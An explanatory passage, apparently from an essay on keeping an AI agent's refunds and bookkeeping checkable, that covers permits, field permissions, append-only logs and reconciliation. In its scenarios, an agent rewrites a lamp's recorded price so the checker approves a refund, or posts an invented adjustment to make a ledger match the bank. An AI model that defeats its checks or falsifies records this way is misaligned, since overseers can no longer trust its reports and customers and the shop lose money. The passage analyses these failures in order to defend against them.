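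A payment company that was willing to change its systems could do more. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a single-use permit, and the service that carries out the action uses it up in the same step as its own write. But the permit stays valid until it expires, even if the manager withdraws the approval a moment after it is issued. A very short expiry time reduces this risk but blocks valid actions that take longer. In one test with 16 simultaneous workers on a desktop computer, almost no actions finished within a tenth of a second.

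*Cordon* (2026) holds back all external actions until their checks pass, and handles any already released through audit or compensation. If the second $36.00 has reached the customer's bank, the shop can only ask for it back.

### Records that the agent can edit

Suppose the shop lets its agent correct orders because customers often mistype their addresses. The checker blocks the $40.00 refund, and the agent concludes that the order is wrong. It changes the price paid for the lamp to $40.00 and proposes the refund again. The checker reads $40.00 from the database and approves the refund.

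An agent that can write to the source of truth can defeat the check without intending fraud. If it has to resolve a difference between two numbers, it can do so by changing the one in the record, and the checker then compares the agent's claim with a value the agent wrote. The check also loses its independence if the agent can choose which copy of the record the checker reads, such as last night's backup, or can write the test that the checker runs.

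Bookkeeping agents are especially exposed to this problem. To close the books each month, a bookkeeper records the month's transactions and confirms that the accounts match outside records such as bank statements. If a missing refund makes the ledger and the bank differ by $36.00, an agent that can post entries can make them match by adding a $36.00 "adjustment" without finding the refund.

In 2025, the research team Penrose Labs tested models on accounting work with AccountingBench. The benchmark used a year of data from a real business, and the models failed, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*. Using a whole year makes the task much harder because each month starts from the previous month's balances, so an adjustment invented in January becomes part of the record for February.

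Newer models do better on separate tasks. Chun, the finance chief of the accounting software company DualEntry, reports that the best of 19 models, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 79.2% on 101 accounting tasks, compared with 39.8% for GPT-4. DualEntry designed and ran the test itself, and the results aren't comparable with those from AccountingBench. An accuracy score also can't show whether a model reported that an account didn't match or forced it to match.

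Recalculating the agent's summary from its own entries is one possible check. In the FinBalance test, described in PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation*, models often reported balance sheets that differed from the ones their entries produced. Like the double-entry rule, recalculating would expose this kind of inconsistency but not an invented adjustment.

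### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

The most direct remedy is to separate write permissions. The checkout software records the price paid, the warehouse records whether the lamp has arrived, and the agent can't write to either field. The agent can still correct addresses if the database sets permissions for each field. If it thinks a price is wrong, it can file a correction for a clerk to approve.

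This works only if the permissions are as narrow as the shop believes, and the access token at PocketOS shows how easily they can be broader. An agent can also change a record indirectly. If the warehouse's software marks a lamp as returned whenever it receives a form, an agent that can send the form can change the record. The shop therefore needs to know which programs and people can cause each field that the checker reads to change.

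In an append-only log, nobody can edit or delete an entry, and a correction is a new entry with its author's name. If the agent changes the lamp's price from $36.00 to $40.00, the original price remains in the log, and the checker can ignore every price that the checkout software didn't write. But the log doesn't prevent false entries, so a checker that reads the latest price without checking who wrote it would still get $40.00.

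The shop also has to choose in advance which source the check will use. The refund check's code or settings should name the database, table and field, so that the agent can't point the checker to a more favourable copy. When two organisations are involved, the approval can contain the address of the record to check, with a digital signature that makes any change to the address detectable.

The blog post *The Clock Said Valid. The World Said Otherwise* (Self-Correcting Systems) and the discussion below it develop this idea for access rights. One commenter notes that a signature on a copy of the log proves who wrote it but not that it is current. Someone could present a genuine old copy from before an approval was withdrawn. The proposed remedy is to number the log's entries and include the latest number in each approval. If that number is 500, the checker rejects any copy that ends before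 entry 500.

If someone withdraws the approval and entry 510 records the withdrawal, a copy that ends at entry 505 is still recent enough to pass. The checker can reduce this risk by storing the highest entry number it has seen, as long as the agent can't reset that number. Reading the live record, where possible, would avoid the problem. The post's program gave the right answer in all seven test cases, but the developer built the simulated source himself, so the post doesn't provide evidence that the design works.

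### When the record is simply wrong

None of these protections helps if the record was wrong from the start. Suppose the checkout software applied the 10% discount to the customer's card payment, but a bug stopped it from saving the discount in the order. The order then shows a payment of $105.50, although the customer paid $94.95. The checker divides $105.50 by the list total of $105.50, finds no discount, and calculates a refund of $40.00 for the lamp. The agent also proposed $40.00, so the check passes.

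To find this error, the shop has to compare the order with a second record of the same payment. Accountants call this reconciliation. A program matches the entries in the two records by order number and lists the differences:

| Entry | Shop's record | Payment company's report | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps and shade | $105.50 | $94.95 | Discount missing from the order |
| Chair | $80.00 | Nothing | Payment failed or hasn't settled yet |
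| Refund for another lamp | $36.00 | $36.00 twice | Duplicate refund |

A bank statement is useful because the agent can't edit it, but it may show a whole day's sales as one deposit, with fees already deducted. The shop might learn that the day's total is $10.55 too low but not which order is responsible. An itemised report from the payment company helps connect the deposit to the orders.

The shop can reconcile all new orders every night rather than each one when a refund comes in. It can mark the orders that match, and the refund check can then require that mark. Most customers return goods days after they pay, so the check would rarely have to wait. The mark is itself a record, so the agent mustn't be able to write it.

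When two records disagree, the checker should return "cannot decide" rather than average them, use the newer one, or pick the one that allows the refund. The shop should decide in advance which record settles which fact. The payment company's ledger is better evidence of how much money moved, and the order is better evidence of what the customer bought. A clerk can then look for an ordinary explanation, such as a fee or a delay, and compare both records with something closer to the sale, such as the customer's receipt. The clerk corrects the wrong record with a new entry that gives the reason, and the software runs the check again.

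One record supports a refund of $36.00 and the other supports $40.00, so the shop can pay the customer $36.00 immediately and hold back the disputed $4.00 until the discrepancy is resolved.

Two records can match and both be wrong, especially if one program produced them. Suppose the checkout software never applied the discount and charged the card $105.50. The order and the payment company's report would agree, and a $40.00 refund would be correct under the shop's rule, because that is what the customer paid for the lamp. But the customer would still have paid $6.55 too much for the other lamp and the shade. Someone would have to compare the charge with the shop's advertised discount to find that error.
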